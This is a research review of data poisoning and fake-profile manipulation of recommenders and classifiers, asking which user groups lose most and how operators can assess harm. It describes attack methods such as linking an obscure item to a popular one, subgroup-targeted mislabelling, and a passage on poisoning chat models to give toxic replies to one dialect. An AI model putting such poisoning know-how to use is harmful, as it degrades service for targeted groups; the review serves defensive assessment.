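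The promotion worked through a second book that the targeted readers were already inclined to like. A group with similar tastes is more likely to have such a book in common, which probably explains the difference. Mao and colleagues measured hit ratios only for the targeted users, so we can't tell from their results how many other people also saw the promoted book.

*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares users inside and outside the targeted group in federated recommenders, where people's devices do part of the training and send in updates instead of their full histories. When older methods promoted an item to one group, its exposure also rose among other users because the groups' tastes overlapped. A newer method, which worked with just 0.1% of participants under the manipulator's control, had little effect outside the targeted group. How far the effects spread therefore depends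 partly on the method the manipulator chooses, and finding no change among users outside a suspected target group doesn't rule out serious damage inside it.

How much fake profiles alter recommendations also depends on the recommender's design. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, fed the same fake profiles to four recommenders. The promoted items' hit ratio rose by 32% in a matrix factorisation model and by 16% to 22% in the other three. The attack had used the matrix factorisation model to tune the profiles, so the comparison doesn't show that this type of model is generally weaker. But because the effect varied between models, an operator can't apply a damage figure from another company's recommender to its own.

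Much like a chatbot generating text, a generative recommender reads a person's recent choices as a sequence and produces the next item's code piece by piece. *AlignPoison* tested promotions that linked an obscure item to a popular one, using false histories that made up 0.5% of the training data. Among people whose latest choice was the popular item, the share with the promoted item in their top ten recommendations rose by 36.7 percentage points for industrial goods, 21.5 for office products and 23.2 for short videos.

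The link mattered far more than how often the promoted item appeared in the data. In a simpler test on industrial goods, with 1% false histories, the share rose by 43.3 points when the histories contained the link and by 0.1 points when they did not. One shopper had chosen cutting oil, an angle gauge and then a popular digital caliper. Before the manipulation, the promoted metal clamp was not among this shopper's top 50 recommendations. Afterwards it came first, displacing a humidity monitor. The shopper had to resemble a fake profile only in having just chosen the caliper. Item-based recommenders have the same item-to-item route, but here it depends on the order of a person's choices. The published figures don't show whether people who had chosen something else also saw the clamp more often.

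### Whether ordinary accuracy fell

Promoting one item seldom reduced average accuracy by much. *AlignPoison* measured how often the top ten contained the item that a person actually chose next:

| Data | No manipulation | 0.5% false histories | 1% false histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial goods | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Office products | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Short videos | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

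The small rises and falls for the two kinds of goods could be due to chance. The drop from 0.06 to 0.04 for short videos could be a loss of anywhere from under a fifth to nearly a half, because the figures are rounded to two decimals. The test also left out everyone whose latest choice was one of the popular items used in the promotions. Recommendations for these people changed most, but the table can't show whether they became less accurate.

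Accuracy can fall sharply when a manipulator sets out to reduce it. Christakopoulou and Banerjee increased the prediction error for particular groups of films by up to 59.3%, with the largest increase among films that the model had previously predicted well. Mao and colleagues measured only the promoted item's exposure and rank, so their experiments don't show whether the rest of each list got worse.

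### What an assessor should inspect

In a nearest-neighbour system, an assessor who knows which profiles are fake can count how many are among each benign user's neighbours for the promoted item. In matrix factorisation, the assessor should compare each user's predictions, rather than their vectors, with the baseline, because two separately trained models may learn different factors and still make the same predictions. Sorting users by their similarity to the fake profiles will then show how far the change spread. This check should include the least similar users, since their predictions may have moved in the opposite direction.

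The assessor should also count how many genuine ratings of the item came from people with tastes like the user's. The item's total number of ratings is a poor guide, since 750 ratings from outside one cluster failed to protect the users in it. A user with a long rating history can still be at risk, because the people who share that user's tastes may never have rated this item.

Finally, the assessor should look for items linked more closely to the promoted item than in the baseline, and check the recommendations of people who like those items or have just chosen them. In the shopping example, this group is everyone who recently chose the caliper. Sorting customers by age, activity or general taste would probably have missed them.

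## Comparing losses between kinds of recommender users

An operator who knows how false ratings spread still doesn't know which kinds of users lose the most. A few researchers have tested this directly, sorting benign users by how far they agree with the majority, how much they rate, how well the recommender fits them, or whether they are men or women. No one kind of user lost the most in every test.

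### Removing suspected spammers from real data

Most researchers add fake profiles to honest data. Shrestha and colleagues instead removed suspected spammers from real Amazon and Yelp review data. Their recommender used matrix factorisation, and they measured its accuracy with root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Reviews | Suspected spammers | Error with them | Error without them | Benign users worse off because of spam |
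|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | 3.26% | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.7% |
| Amazon health | 4.12% | 1.056 | 1.053 | 5.6% |
| Yelp hotels | 14.92% | 1.124 | 1.125 | 4% |
| Yelp restaurants | 20.25% | 1.039 | 1.034 | 26.6% |

For restaurants, the average error changed by only 0.005, yet by the researchers' count more than a quarter of benign users (roughly 7,300 people) received worse recommendations. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the wide range in the last column to the amount of spam. That explanation fits beauty products and restaurants but not hotels, where suspected spammers were over three times as common as in health products but fewer users were worse off. The researchers don't say how much a user's error had to rise for them to count that user as worse off, so some of the cases may be due to chance.

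To see who was affected, they gave each person a score for agreement with the rating that each product "deserves", an average that gives more weight to people who usually agree with it:

agreement score = 1 − (average distance from the deserved ratings ÷ 4)

Someone who is typically one star away scores 0.75. The researchers called this score "reliability" in 2018 and "fairness" in a later study. Among restaurant reviewers, removing the spam significantly helped people who scored between 0.4 and 0.5 and people who scored above 0.7. Among buyers of health products, it helped those between 0.2 and 0.4 and those above 0.7. In both groups, it helped very typical and rather untypical raters, while people in between showed no clear difference.

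Shrestha and colleagues suggest that two styles of spamming are responsible. Crude spammers give ratings that most customers would reject, and camouflaged spammers mostly rate as the majority does. Suppose that a simple recommender predicts a product's average rating, and that eight customers gave the product 2 stars and two gave it 5:

| Added ratings | Prediction | Error for someone who would give 2 | Error for someone who would give 5 |
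|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Five crude ratings of 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Five camouflaged ratings of 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The crude ratings hurt the typical customer and happen to help the unusual one, while the camouflaged ratings do the opposite. Both customers could lose overall if crude spam appeared mainly on products that typical customers consider and camouflaged spam appeared mainly on products that unusual customers consider. The researchers didn't separate the two styles of spammer to test this, so it remains a plausible guess.

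The example also resolves an apparent conflict with the experiments on fake profiles, in which people who resembled the profiles were often the most affected. Resembling a fake profile affects how far a person's predicted rating moves, but a false 5 makes the prediction more accurate for someone who would sincerely give a 5.

### Five algorithms and a misleading percentage

*An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks* (Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, 2021) repeated the comparison with an item-based nearest-neighbour recommender and four forms of matrix factorisation. One of the five ranks items without predicting ratings, so the researchers measured rating errors only for the other four.

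On Yelp, removing suspected spammers lowered the error for nearly every group in which the difference was significant. On Amazon, removing them tended to make predictions worse for users with agreement scores above 0.4 and better for users at or below 0.4, the level that the researchers treat as non-mainstream. Across 32 comparisons for these non-mainstream users, covering four score bands, four algorithms and two kinds of product, the error fell significantly in 14, rose in 5 and showed no clear change in 13.

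The researchers think mainstream users lost useful information. Suspected spammers on Amazon gave mostly 4s and 5s, much like everyone else, so their ratings helped the recommender predict common tastes. As in the 2018 study, many of the suspected spammers may have been sincere customers, so the worse predictions for mainstream users don't show that spam helps them.

A second measure, how near the top of each list the recommender placed items the person liked, supports that caution. On Amazon, this score improved without the spammers in 28 of the 47 significant comparisons, and it improved for mainstream users too. Their top five recommendations often got better even though their predicted ratings became less accurate. People choose from the list, so the ranking score probably reflects their experience better than rating accuracy does.

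In their introduction, Shrestha and colleagues highlight non-mainstream users and state that 25%–29% of benign Amazon users "would not be equally satisfied" by a recommender under attack. This range is the non-mainstream group's share of all users. The researchers counted 48,929 of the 167,725 beauty reviewers (29%) and 78,854 of the 311,636 health reviewers (25%) at or below 0.4. Both totals include suspected spammers, and among benign users alone the shares are 30% and 26%. They measured the average error in each band but did not count how many people in it were worse off.

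The group is also surprisingly large. A score of 0.4 means that a person's ratings are 2.4 stars from the deserved ones on average. If a product deserves 4 stars, only a one-star rating is that far away, yet most ratings of the affected Amazon products were 4s and 5s. The published formula may explain this. It calculates a deserved rating by multiplying each rating by the rater's agreement score, adding the results and dividing by the number of raters, but a proper weighted average would divide by the sum of the scores. If ten people with scores of 0.8 all give a product 5 stars, the formula puts the deserved rating at 4.0, and all ten appear to be a star off. If the researchers' program used the formula as printed, some users may have been classed as "non-mainstream" because they liked what they bought and rated it highly.

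One pair of results from the two studies should have matched but did not. Both times the researchers ran the same matrix factorisation method, with the same settings, on beauty data with the same numbers of users and ratings:

| Study | Error with suspected spammers | Error without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.871 | 0.901 |
| 2021 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

Removing the spammers made predictions worse in 2018 and better in 2021. The errors before removal differ by 0.041 between the two years, which is more than either effect. The researchers labelled slightly more people as spammers in 2021 (3.57% instead of 3.26%), but that increase seems too small to explain the reversal. For the other three datasets, the errors agree to within 0.003, but the effects of removing spam are about as small. Average differences of this size are weak evidence about whether spam harms users.

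### What the spam labels capture

On Yelp, both studies treated anyone with at least one filtered review as a spammer. *Reviews in motion* (Amos, Maio and Mittal, 2022) lists the four reasons Yelp gives for marking a review "not recommended": a conflict of interest, a request from the business, doubts about reliability, and lack of usefulness. A sincere review could therefore be filtered just for being uninformative. Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, who collected the Yelp data for their own research, note in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* that the filter's algorithm is a trade secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reason applied to which review.

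The filter also disadvantages newcomers. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) compared about 708,000 reviews that Yelp recommended with 179,000 that it did not. Reviews by people with few friends and few earlier reviews were less likely to be recommended, even after the researchers allowed for each review's length, spelling, tone and estimated likelihood of being fake. That estimate came from a simple text classifier, so some undetected fakes may have influenced the result. Newcomers were common in the data that Shrestha and colleagues used, where the average restaurant reviewer had written fewer than two reviews. Some of the harm they attribute to spammers may therefore come from the sincere ratings of occasional reviewers.

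Yelp also changes its decisions. In 2020 Amos and colleagues revisited the Chicago hotels and restaurants that Mukherjee and colleagues had studied in 2012, and found that 8.69% of the reviews had moved between the two classes. In a separate set, some reviews moved as many as five times in eleven months. Most of the 2012 labels survived, so instability alone does not overturn the results, though a stable label can still be wrong. Amos and colleagues also found that Yelp seems to classify reviews mostly by author, so a single reclassification could move a person, with all their ratings, from the spammers to the benign users.

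More recent figures also separate filtering from fraud. Of the about 22 million reviews Yelp received in 2025, its software did not recommend 17%, and its staff removed a further 11%, including reviews from accounts they had closed for breaking the rules.

Amos and colleagues report that filtered reviews do not affect a business's Yelp star rating, so a recommender trained on those reviews represents Yelp without its filter. The 26.6% is better read as an estimate of how many people such a filter might protect than as a count of customers harmed by spam.

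The Amazon labels, based on favourable reviews that at most 40% of voters found helpful, have different weaknesses. Shrestha and colleagues mention no minimum number of votes, so one unhelpful vote might be enough for a review to qualify. The rule also ignores low ratings, so someone who posts one-star reviews to damage a competitor is labelled benign. Because those ratings contradict the majority's, that person is probably placed in the non-mainstream group. The group may therefore contain some of the manipulators whose effect on it the researchers wanted to measure.

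### Why real shifts look smaller than simulated ones

Suspected spam moved predicted ratings by 0.047 to 0.150 points on average in the 2018 study and by 0.087 to 0.160 in 2021. Shrestha and colleagues report that the shift in earlier simulations was between 0.5 and 1.5, and suggest that the real shifts may be too small to promote or demote a product.

In simulations, researchers usually direct many fake profiles at a few items and measure the shift for those items. Shrestha and colleagues instead used real data and averaged over products with at least one suspected review, whether that was one review among hundreds or nine out of ten were suspected. If 95 of 100 such products shifted by 0.05 points and the other five by 1.5, the average would be 0.12, well within the range they observed, but customers who considered those five products would face a shift as large as any in the simulations.

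Other features of the method raise or lower the real figures. The 2021 study averaged the size of each change and ignored its sign, so small random differences between two training runs increase the average instead of cancelling out. Deleting sincere ratings probably increases it too, while missing some spammers lowers it.

Lam and Riedl found that a small average shift can still put an item into many more people's lists. In the 2021 study, however, restaurants with suspected reviews appeared in about 1.3% to 1.4% of top-five lists whether or not the recommender learned from the spammers. The average effect of scattered spam on these sites therefore seems to have been weak. An operator checking whether a concentrated campaign has succeeded should look at the shift for each product separately.

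### How much a person rates

Simulations let researchers compare groups without relying on doubtful labels. Deldjoo and colleagues tried to push an unsuitable item into one chosen person's top ten, then repeated the attempt for other people and items. They called users highly active if they had rated more items than the median user, and slightly active if they had rated fewer. One type of attack assumed that the manipulator knew some of the person's tastes. The other assumed that the manipulator knew of people with similar tastes. The table shows how often small attacks, with 2 to 50 fake profiles, succeeded on average across four algorithms:

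| Users | Manipulator knows some of the person's tastes | Manipulator knows similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, slightly active | 28.8% | 66.7% |
| Yelp, highly active | 44.0% | 72.5% |
| MovieLens, slightly active | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| MovieLens, highly active | 12.1% | 25.6% |

Attacks succeeded more often against highly active users than against slightly active ones on Yelp, and less often on MovieLens. For the first type of attack, the ratio of the success rate among highly active users to the rate among slightly active ones averaged 2.39 on Yelp, where one algorithm's extreme result inflated the average, and 0.66 on MovieLens. For the second type, the ratio was 1.09 on Yelp, so highly active users were at almost no disadvantage there, and 0.68 on MovieLens.

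The algorithm mattered too. In the matrix factorisation model, all four ratios for small attacks lay between 1.04 and 1.12. An operator using such a model might find hardly any difference in losses between active and less active users.

Deldjoo and colleagues conjecture that data density explains the reversal. MovieLens users had filled in 4.5% of all possible ratings, and Yelp users less than 0.1%. In sparse data, a slightly active person's few ratings give a manipulator little to imitate. A highly active person in dense data has neighbours with long rating histories, and a few fake profiles can't easily outweigh those neighbours.

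The conjecture fits a pattern in the table. The average Yelp user in the sample had rated about five businesses, while the average MovieLens user had rated about 166 films, so a "highly active" Yelp user may well have rated fewer items than a "slightly active" MovieLens user. In rough order from fewest ratings to most, the four groups' success rates for the first type of attack are 29%, 44%, 21% and 12%. The risk may rise as a profile becomes long enough to imitate, then fall as genuine ratings accumulate. But Yelp and MovieLens differ in many ways besides density, and two datasets are too few to confirm this explanation.

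Other evidence supports only part of the conjecture. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) reports that altering a recommender's learned numbers tends to do less damage when the data are denser, and cites a similar result for fake profiles. Denser data thus seem to protect users as a whole, but this does not explain why active users would be more exposed on one site and less exposed on another.

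Deldjoo and colleagues measured the manipulator's success, not the user's loss of accuracy. A successful attack takes up one of the ten places in a person's list, but the other nine recommendations may be better, worse or unchanged. Each attack also targeted the same person whose list the researchers checked. The results therefore show who is easy to target, but provide little evidence about who is harmed by an attack on someone else.

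### How well the recommender fits a person

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, sorted users by how closely the recommender reproduced their past choices. They counted users as affected if a promoted item entered their top 50 recommendations. Only a minority were affected, and users whose past choices the recommender reproduced well were more likely to be. Without any defence, the average promoted item reached at most 1.8% of the users who had not already chosen it.

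Zhang and colleagues argue that a recommender that can trace subtle links in a person's history can also pick up false links that a manipulator has planted. In one example, the promoted item's similarity score was 0.76 with a user the recommender fitted well and 0.53 with a user it fitted poorly. This is consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding that groups with coherent tastes are easier to influence than random groups.

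This is compatible with the results for non-mainstream users on Amazon, whom a recommender probably fits less well, because the studies measured different harms. Zhang and colleagues counted who saw a promoted item, while Shrestha and colleagues measured errors across a person's ratings. A well-fitted user may see one unwanted item in an otherwise excellent list, while a non-mainstream user may never see that item but still get slightly worse predictions for many others.

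Which users were affected also changed during training. Zhang and colleagues checked the same users ten times during one training run on records of places people had visited. Most were never affected, almost nobody was affected at all ten checks, and most of those affected at some point changed status more than once. If the affected users also change between successive versions of a continually updated recommender, a single check will miss many of the people who were affected earlier or will be affected later.

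### Attacks meant to widen the gap between men and women

In the experiments so far, any difference between groups was a side effect of promoting items or of ordinary spam. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, studied a manipulator who wants to make the service less equal, for example to damage a competitor's reputation. They used film choices from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

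They attacked two neural-network recommenders, NCF and LightGCN, in ordinary and fairness-trained versions. Fairness training adds a penalty whenever the model's training error differs between men and women, which pushes the model to fit both groups equally well. The table shows a ranking score before and after the attack, on a scale where 100 is a perfect list:

| Recommender | Men | Women | Gap |
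|---|---|---|---|
| Music, NCF | 24.64 → 23.67 | 24.44 → 21.46 | 0.20 → 2.21 |
| Music, NCF with fairness training | 26.08 → 26.69 | 26.13 → 25.44 | 0.05 → 1.25 |
| Music, LightGCN | 26.01 → 23.29 | 23.86 → 19.27 | 2.15 → 4.02 |
| Music, LightGCN with fairness training | 23.74 → 21.08 | 23.87 → 17.67 | 0.13 → 3.41 |
| Films, NCF | 5.25 → 5.61 | 5.16 → 5.43 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| Films, NCF with fairness training | 4.42 → 4.68 | 4.47 → 4.76 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
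| Films, LightGCN | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| Films, LightGCN with fairness training | 6.17 → 6.09 | 6.08 → 5.95 | 0.09 → 0.14 |

Women who used the fairness-trained LightGCN for music lost the most. Their score dropped by 6.20 points, or 26%, while men's dropped by 2.66 points, or 11%. In the ordinary version, women lost 4.59 points and ended with a higher score, 19.27 instead of 17.67. Wang and Ge conclude that fairness training weakened the attack, because the final gap between men and women was 3.41 points, compared with 4.02 in the ordinary version. The gap was narrower partly because men also ended with a lower score under fairness training, so an operator who tracked only the gap would have preferred the version that served both groups worse.

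Both versions of NCF show the opposite problem in the film data. The gap between men and women widened even though both groups got better recommendations on average. The gap still matters to an operator who has promised equal service, but a report should list it separately from losses.

Wang and Ge also report that the attack increased the gap in fairness-trained systems by an average of 1,260%. The percentage is so large because the gaps were small to begin with. An increase from 0.05 to 1.25 points counts as 2,400%, and one from 0.09 to 0.14 as 56%. The changes in the film data are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the published tables give no range for repeated training runs. The music results are larger but come from only 319 men and 220 women, and the manipulator added 60 fake profiles, about 9% of all profiles after the attack. In a further test of NCF on the music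 data, the gap was widest with 20 fake profiles, so adding more did not always do more damage.

### What carries over to another system

The most transferable result, which the experiments with fake profiles also showed, is that average accuracy is a poor warning sign of manipulation. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024), adding fake users raised a ranking score for real users on one film dataset, while accuracy declined slowly on two other datasets.

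A difference between groups on one dataset can reverse on another. Highly active users were at greater risk on Yelp and at lower risk on MovieLens, and with one algorithm there was almost no difference on either. An operator therefore can't rely on another company's results to decide whether to protect heavy or non-mainstream users. It has to compare the groups on its own data, using several versions of its own recommender. Since the groups overlap, it should also examine them in combination. If non-mainstream users lose more, for instance, it may be because they have rated fewer items.

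Percentages of harmed users transfer even less well. A figure like 26.6% depends on who counts as a manipulator, what the baseline leaves out and how much worse a person's service must become for them to count as harmed. An assessor who reports such a figure should state all three, and whether it includes only people who individually lost something or everyone in a group whose average fell.

All of these researchers worked with stored records and recommenders they had trained themselves, so they could not observe whether people clicked on the promoted items, bought them or stopped trusting the service. An operator can use the experiments to decide which users to check first, but needs data from purchases, returns, complaints and interviews to measure the harm to those users.

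## Checking whether small groups lose more

The comparisons between recommender users did not test group size directly. The usual argument is that false signals harm small groups most, because a small group supplies few genuine signals and a manipulator needs few false ones to outweigh them.

Suppose that a system learns from a million signals, that 10,000 of them (1%) are false, and that all the false ones concern one group. If the group supplies 5% of the 990,000 genuine signals, it supplies 49,500. The false signals then make up 10,000 ÷ 59,500, or about 17%, of what the system learns about that group. If the group supplies half of the genuine signals, the same 10,000 make up only 2%. In general, where c is the contamination rate of the whole system and g is the group's share of the genuine signals:

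contamination rate within the group = c ÷ (c + (1 − c) × g)

| Group's share of genuine signals | Contamination rate within the group, if 1% of all signals are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 16.8% |
| 1% | 50.3% |

The table assumes that a manipulator sends as many false signals about a small group as about a large one. Someone selling to a mass market has little reason to do that. If the manipulator spreads false signals across groups in the same proportions as the genuine ones, every group has a contamination rate of 1%.

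Even if a small group's members lose more on average than other users, the group also doesn't necessarily bear most of the total harm. A group with 5% of users bears more than half of the harm only if its members lose, on average, over 19 times as much as other users.

### What a worst-case proof establishes

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that in some situations no learning method can protect a small group from false data. The classifier in its proof makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each training example has the same chance α, below one half, of falling under a manipulator's control. The manipulator can replace those examples with anything and knows the learning method, the true population and all the other data. The learner sees only the resulting mix of original and replaced examples.

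They measure unfairness mainly by the difference between two groups' approval rates, called the demographic parity gap. Let P be the smaller group's share of the population. For some sets of candidate classifiers, whatever method the learner uses to choose among them, there is a population and a manipulator that together produce both of these results with a probability of at least one half:

added error ≥ the smaller of α ÷ (1 − α) and 2P(1 − P)

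added gap ≥ the smaller of α ÷ [2P(1 − P)(1 − α)] and 1

"Added" means compared with a better classifier that was available. With 1% contamination, the gap grows by at least 2 percentage points if the groups are equally large, 11 points if the smaller group is 5% of the population, and 51 points if it is 1%. If the smaller group is 0.5% of the population, the bound reaches 100 points. For small groups, halving the group's size or doubling the contamination rate roughly doubles the bound.

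In another of their theorems, the gap grows by at least α ÷ 2P, or 10 points for a group of 5%, even though the learner ends up with a classifier as accurate as any available.

More data doesn't help, because the manipulator can make two different populations look the same. For example, a lender's majority applicants might mostly repay and its minority applicants mostly default, with two rare kinds of application, A and B. In the first population, A comes from minority applicants who repay and B from majority applicants who default. In the second, A and B are swapped. Whichever population is real, the manipulator adds false records copied from the other until half of the A records and half of the B records are false. Both populations then produce identical data. A larger sample measures the same mixture more precisely, but the lender still has to guess which population is real.

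With 1% contamination and a 5% minority, a wrong guess means rejecting all the minority applicants who would have repaid, about 10% of that group. It also means approving the majority applicants who will default, about 0.5% of the majority. The example is extreme in other ways, since even the right guess leaves an 89-point gap between the groups' approval rates.

The theorem describes a worst case for fairness in classification, so it doesn't predict what an ordinary spammer will do to a recommender. It also doesn't hold for every set of candidate classifiers. For example, a learner that is allowed to approve everybody can always close the gap. Konstantinov and Lampert also constructed learning methods that, given enough data, keep the damage within a constant multiple of their lower bounds. They assume the learner has only one dataset of unknown quality, so an operator with even a small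 set of verified signals may do better.

Two years later, in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) studied the related question of how much accuracy a learner loses if it must treat groups equally, and their answer was less pessimistic. They let the classifier decide some cases by a weighted coin toss. With this change, a learner that must equalise approval rates loses accuracy only in proportion to α, as it would without any fairness rule. If it must equalise approval rates among people who deserve approval, the worst-case loss grows with the square root of α, so 1% contamination could reduce accuracy by on the order of 10%. Under some stricter rules, a large loss remains possible even with randomisation.

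These learners equalise the groups in the contaminated data, so a real gap can remain. Blum and colleagues show that false data can shift a group's apparent approval rate by up to the contamination rate within that group (the formula in the table above). A fair system could look unfair by up to 17 points for a group of 5%, and an operator who corrected for that gap would make the system unfair.

### Attacks aimed at subgroups

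Jagielski and colleagues measured what happens when a manipulator targets one part of the population. They trained classifiers on photographs, faces, film reviews and census records, and added mislabelled examples that resembled the members of one group. Some groups shared recorded attributes, such as race, age or education. Each of the other groups was one of 100 clusters of examples that a model represented as similar.

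The table shows results for their larger models when there were as many false examples as genuine examples from the cluster. Damage is in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the five clusters that lost most. The last two columns are approximate and are calculated from the sizes of the clusters and training sets.

| Task | Target damage | Collateral damage | Cluster's share of the data | Cluster's share of all added errors |
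|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 61.6 | 1.3 | 0.7% | 26% |
| Judging film reviews | 12.9 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 21% |
| Classifying faces by gender | 38.5 | 2.9 | 0.5% | 7% |

Members of the targeted clusters each lost far more than anyone else. But the clusters were so small that most of the added errors fell outside them, even though the attack was designed to spare everyone else. Some of the added errors outside the clusters may be chance variation between training runs, since one of the smaller models appeared to improve slightly there.

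Attacks on named demographic groups also worked. In the census data, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when false examples outnumbered genuine ones two to one. In the face data, accuracy for one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%, while accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The 40-point drop, the largest in the face test, was exactly the same whether the attack was small, medium or large. This suggests that the researchers had only a handful of test images for that group (with five, two mistakes would produce the drop), so the result may be weak evidence that minorities lose more.

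Clusters were usually easier to damage than demographic groups. With twice as many false examples as genuine ones, the five worst-hit clusters in the census data lost 36.7 points on average, compared with 19.5 for the five worst-hit demographic groups. In the face data, the figures were 33.5 and 19.2.

Jagielski and colleagues scaled each attack to the size of its target, so their results don't show whether a fixed number of false signals does more damage to a smaller group. They also chose which groups to report after measuring the damage, which exaggerates the damage.

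### Why size alone is a poor guide

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, came closer to testing the arithmetic. They looked for the smallest number of false examples that would make a classifier wrong about at least half of a group. This was a raw count, so small groups should have needed far fewer examples if size were decisive. They tested 12,317 groups in artificial data and 2,736 in census records, and in neither did they find a strong correlation between a group's size and the number of examples needed.

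The number of false examples needed varied widely between similar groups. Among women in clerical jobs in the census data, the number needed for those recorded as "unmarried" was 2% of the training data, or about 310 records. For those recorded as "not in family", it was 7%, or about 1,100. The two groups were of similar size, and the unmanipulated classifier was right about everyone in both.

The best predictor was how much worse the classifier would fit the rest of the data if it were wrong about the group. A group at the edge of the population is easy to attack because the classifier can change its decisions about that group without changing its decisions about others. A group surrounded by people who should receive the same decision is harder to attack because the false signals have to outweigh the neighbours' genuine signals as well as the group's own. The arithmetic above does not include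 the neighbours' signals.

The overall difficulty of the task also mattered. Where the two classes overlapped, most groups were easy to attack and differed little. In one such dataset, attacking even the hardest group that Rose and colleagues illustrated took false examples equal to only 3.5% of the data. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the figure ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. A group's position therefore matters most in systems that otherwise work well.

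Rose and colleagues used only linear classifiers, which draw one straight boundary through the whole population. A larger model can bend its boundary around a small group, so data from the group's neighbours has less influence on how the group is classified. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested this in 1,626 experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, reversing the labels of some members of each targeted group. When false labels outnumbered genuine ones two to one, damage to the targeted group was higher in the largest models than in the smallest, by 89% for census records, 45% for comments and 22% for photographs.

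Yet the smallest groups lost little accuracy, averaging 4 points in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even in strong attacks in which most of their labels were false. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not apply what they had learned from some members of such a group to the others. If a system has barely learned what a group's members have in common, its treatment of them can therefore be hard to manipulate, however contaminated their data are. But such a system may serve them poorly even without manipulation.

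Model size made the most difference for groups of intermediate size. On 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, one small language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. A group of 5,541 comments lost 79 points on average, and for the largest groups the models differed by only a point or two. But Gupta and colleagues, like Jagielski and colleagues, scaled their attacks to group size, so bigger groups also received more false labels. Part of the rise in damage with group size may therefore reflect bigger attacks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models are especially vulnerable where groups are underrepresented, which fits their middle-sized groups but not their smallest ones.

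### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later research gives more support to the idea that position matters. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on individual images instead of groups. The manipulator controlled 1% of the training data and knew almost everything about the system. Across 900 attacks on 100 pictures of aeroplanes, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

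An image was easier to attack if the unmanipulated model classified it less reliably. Xu and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on clean data and scored each image by how often the model classified it correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on images with low scores. On images with high scores, the success rate was as low as 47%, depending on which wrong label the manipulator wanted.

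This seems to conflict with *Fragile Giants*, where small groups were hard to attack even though the models had barely learned to recognise them. The difference in method probably explains this. Xu and colleagues tuned each attack to one known image, while Gupta and colleagues needed false labels on some members to change decisions about others. Members of a poorly modelled group might therefore be easier to harm one at a time than together.

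Language may be a more serious case for small groups. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, trained small chat models on ordinary instructions mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic, stereotyped replies. When these examples made up as little as 1% of the data, the models' replies to that dialect became markedly more toxic, while replies to the same requests in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model. Every toxic example was in the targeted dialect, so the result shows that a manipulator can confine harm mostly to one group of speakers, but not whether that group is easier to harm than others. Testing that would require running the same attack on Standard American English.

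*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that manipulators may find it easier to saturate the available text in languages with little material online. This is plausible by the same arithmetic as at the start of this section, because a model has fewer genuine texts to learn from in such a language. But it is a conjecture, and it is unknown how far the model's knowledge from other languages would counteract the false text.

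The experiments suggest that a small group can lose far more per person when a manipulator targets it and the system treats its members alike but differently from everyone else. A group's small size alone predicts little about how much its members lose.

### How to check a particular system

An assessor should choose the groups, the measure of loss and the size of loss that counts as harm before looking at any results. Suppose someone tests 100 groups of 50 users, and every user has a 90% chance of getting a good answer. By luck alone, the five worst groups will average about 80%. Anyone who picked out those groups afterwards would report a ten-point disadvantage that doesn't exist. An unexpected result is still worth following up, but on users and training runs that weren't used to find it.

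The list of groups to check should include demographic groups where the operator lawfully holds that information, and languages or dialects where the system handles text. It should also include groups defined by behaviour, such as people with short histories, people who often disagree with the majority and people who use a rare feature. Clusters taken from the system's own representation of its users should be included because they suffered so much damage in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues. Another group, based on the method Xu and colleagues used, is the users whose results change most when the operator retrains the system on clean data.

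Behaviour can also stand in for missing demographic data. Yan and colleagues describe a manipulator who reaches older people by targeting everyone who has bought certain items, such as medicines and walking canes. An operator who doesn't know its customers' ages can look for losses among the same buyers. Some of these buyers will be younger, which will probably make any difference between age groups look smaller than it is.

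For each group, the assessor should record the number of genuine signals and, if known, the contamination rate, then compare the loss with the noise floor. Running two versions helps when testing simulated manipulation on a private copy of the system. In one, every group receives the same number of false signals, which shows whom a manipulator with a limited budget could harm most. In the other, the number is proportional to the group's size, which shows whose results change most at the same contamination rate. Much of the confusion about small groups comes from comparing studies that allocated false signals differently.

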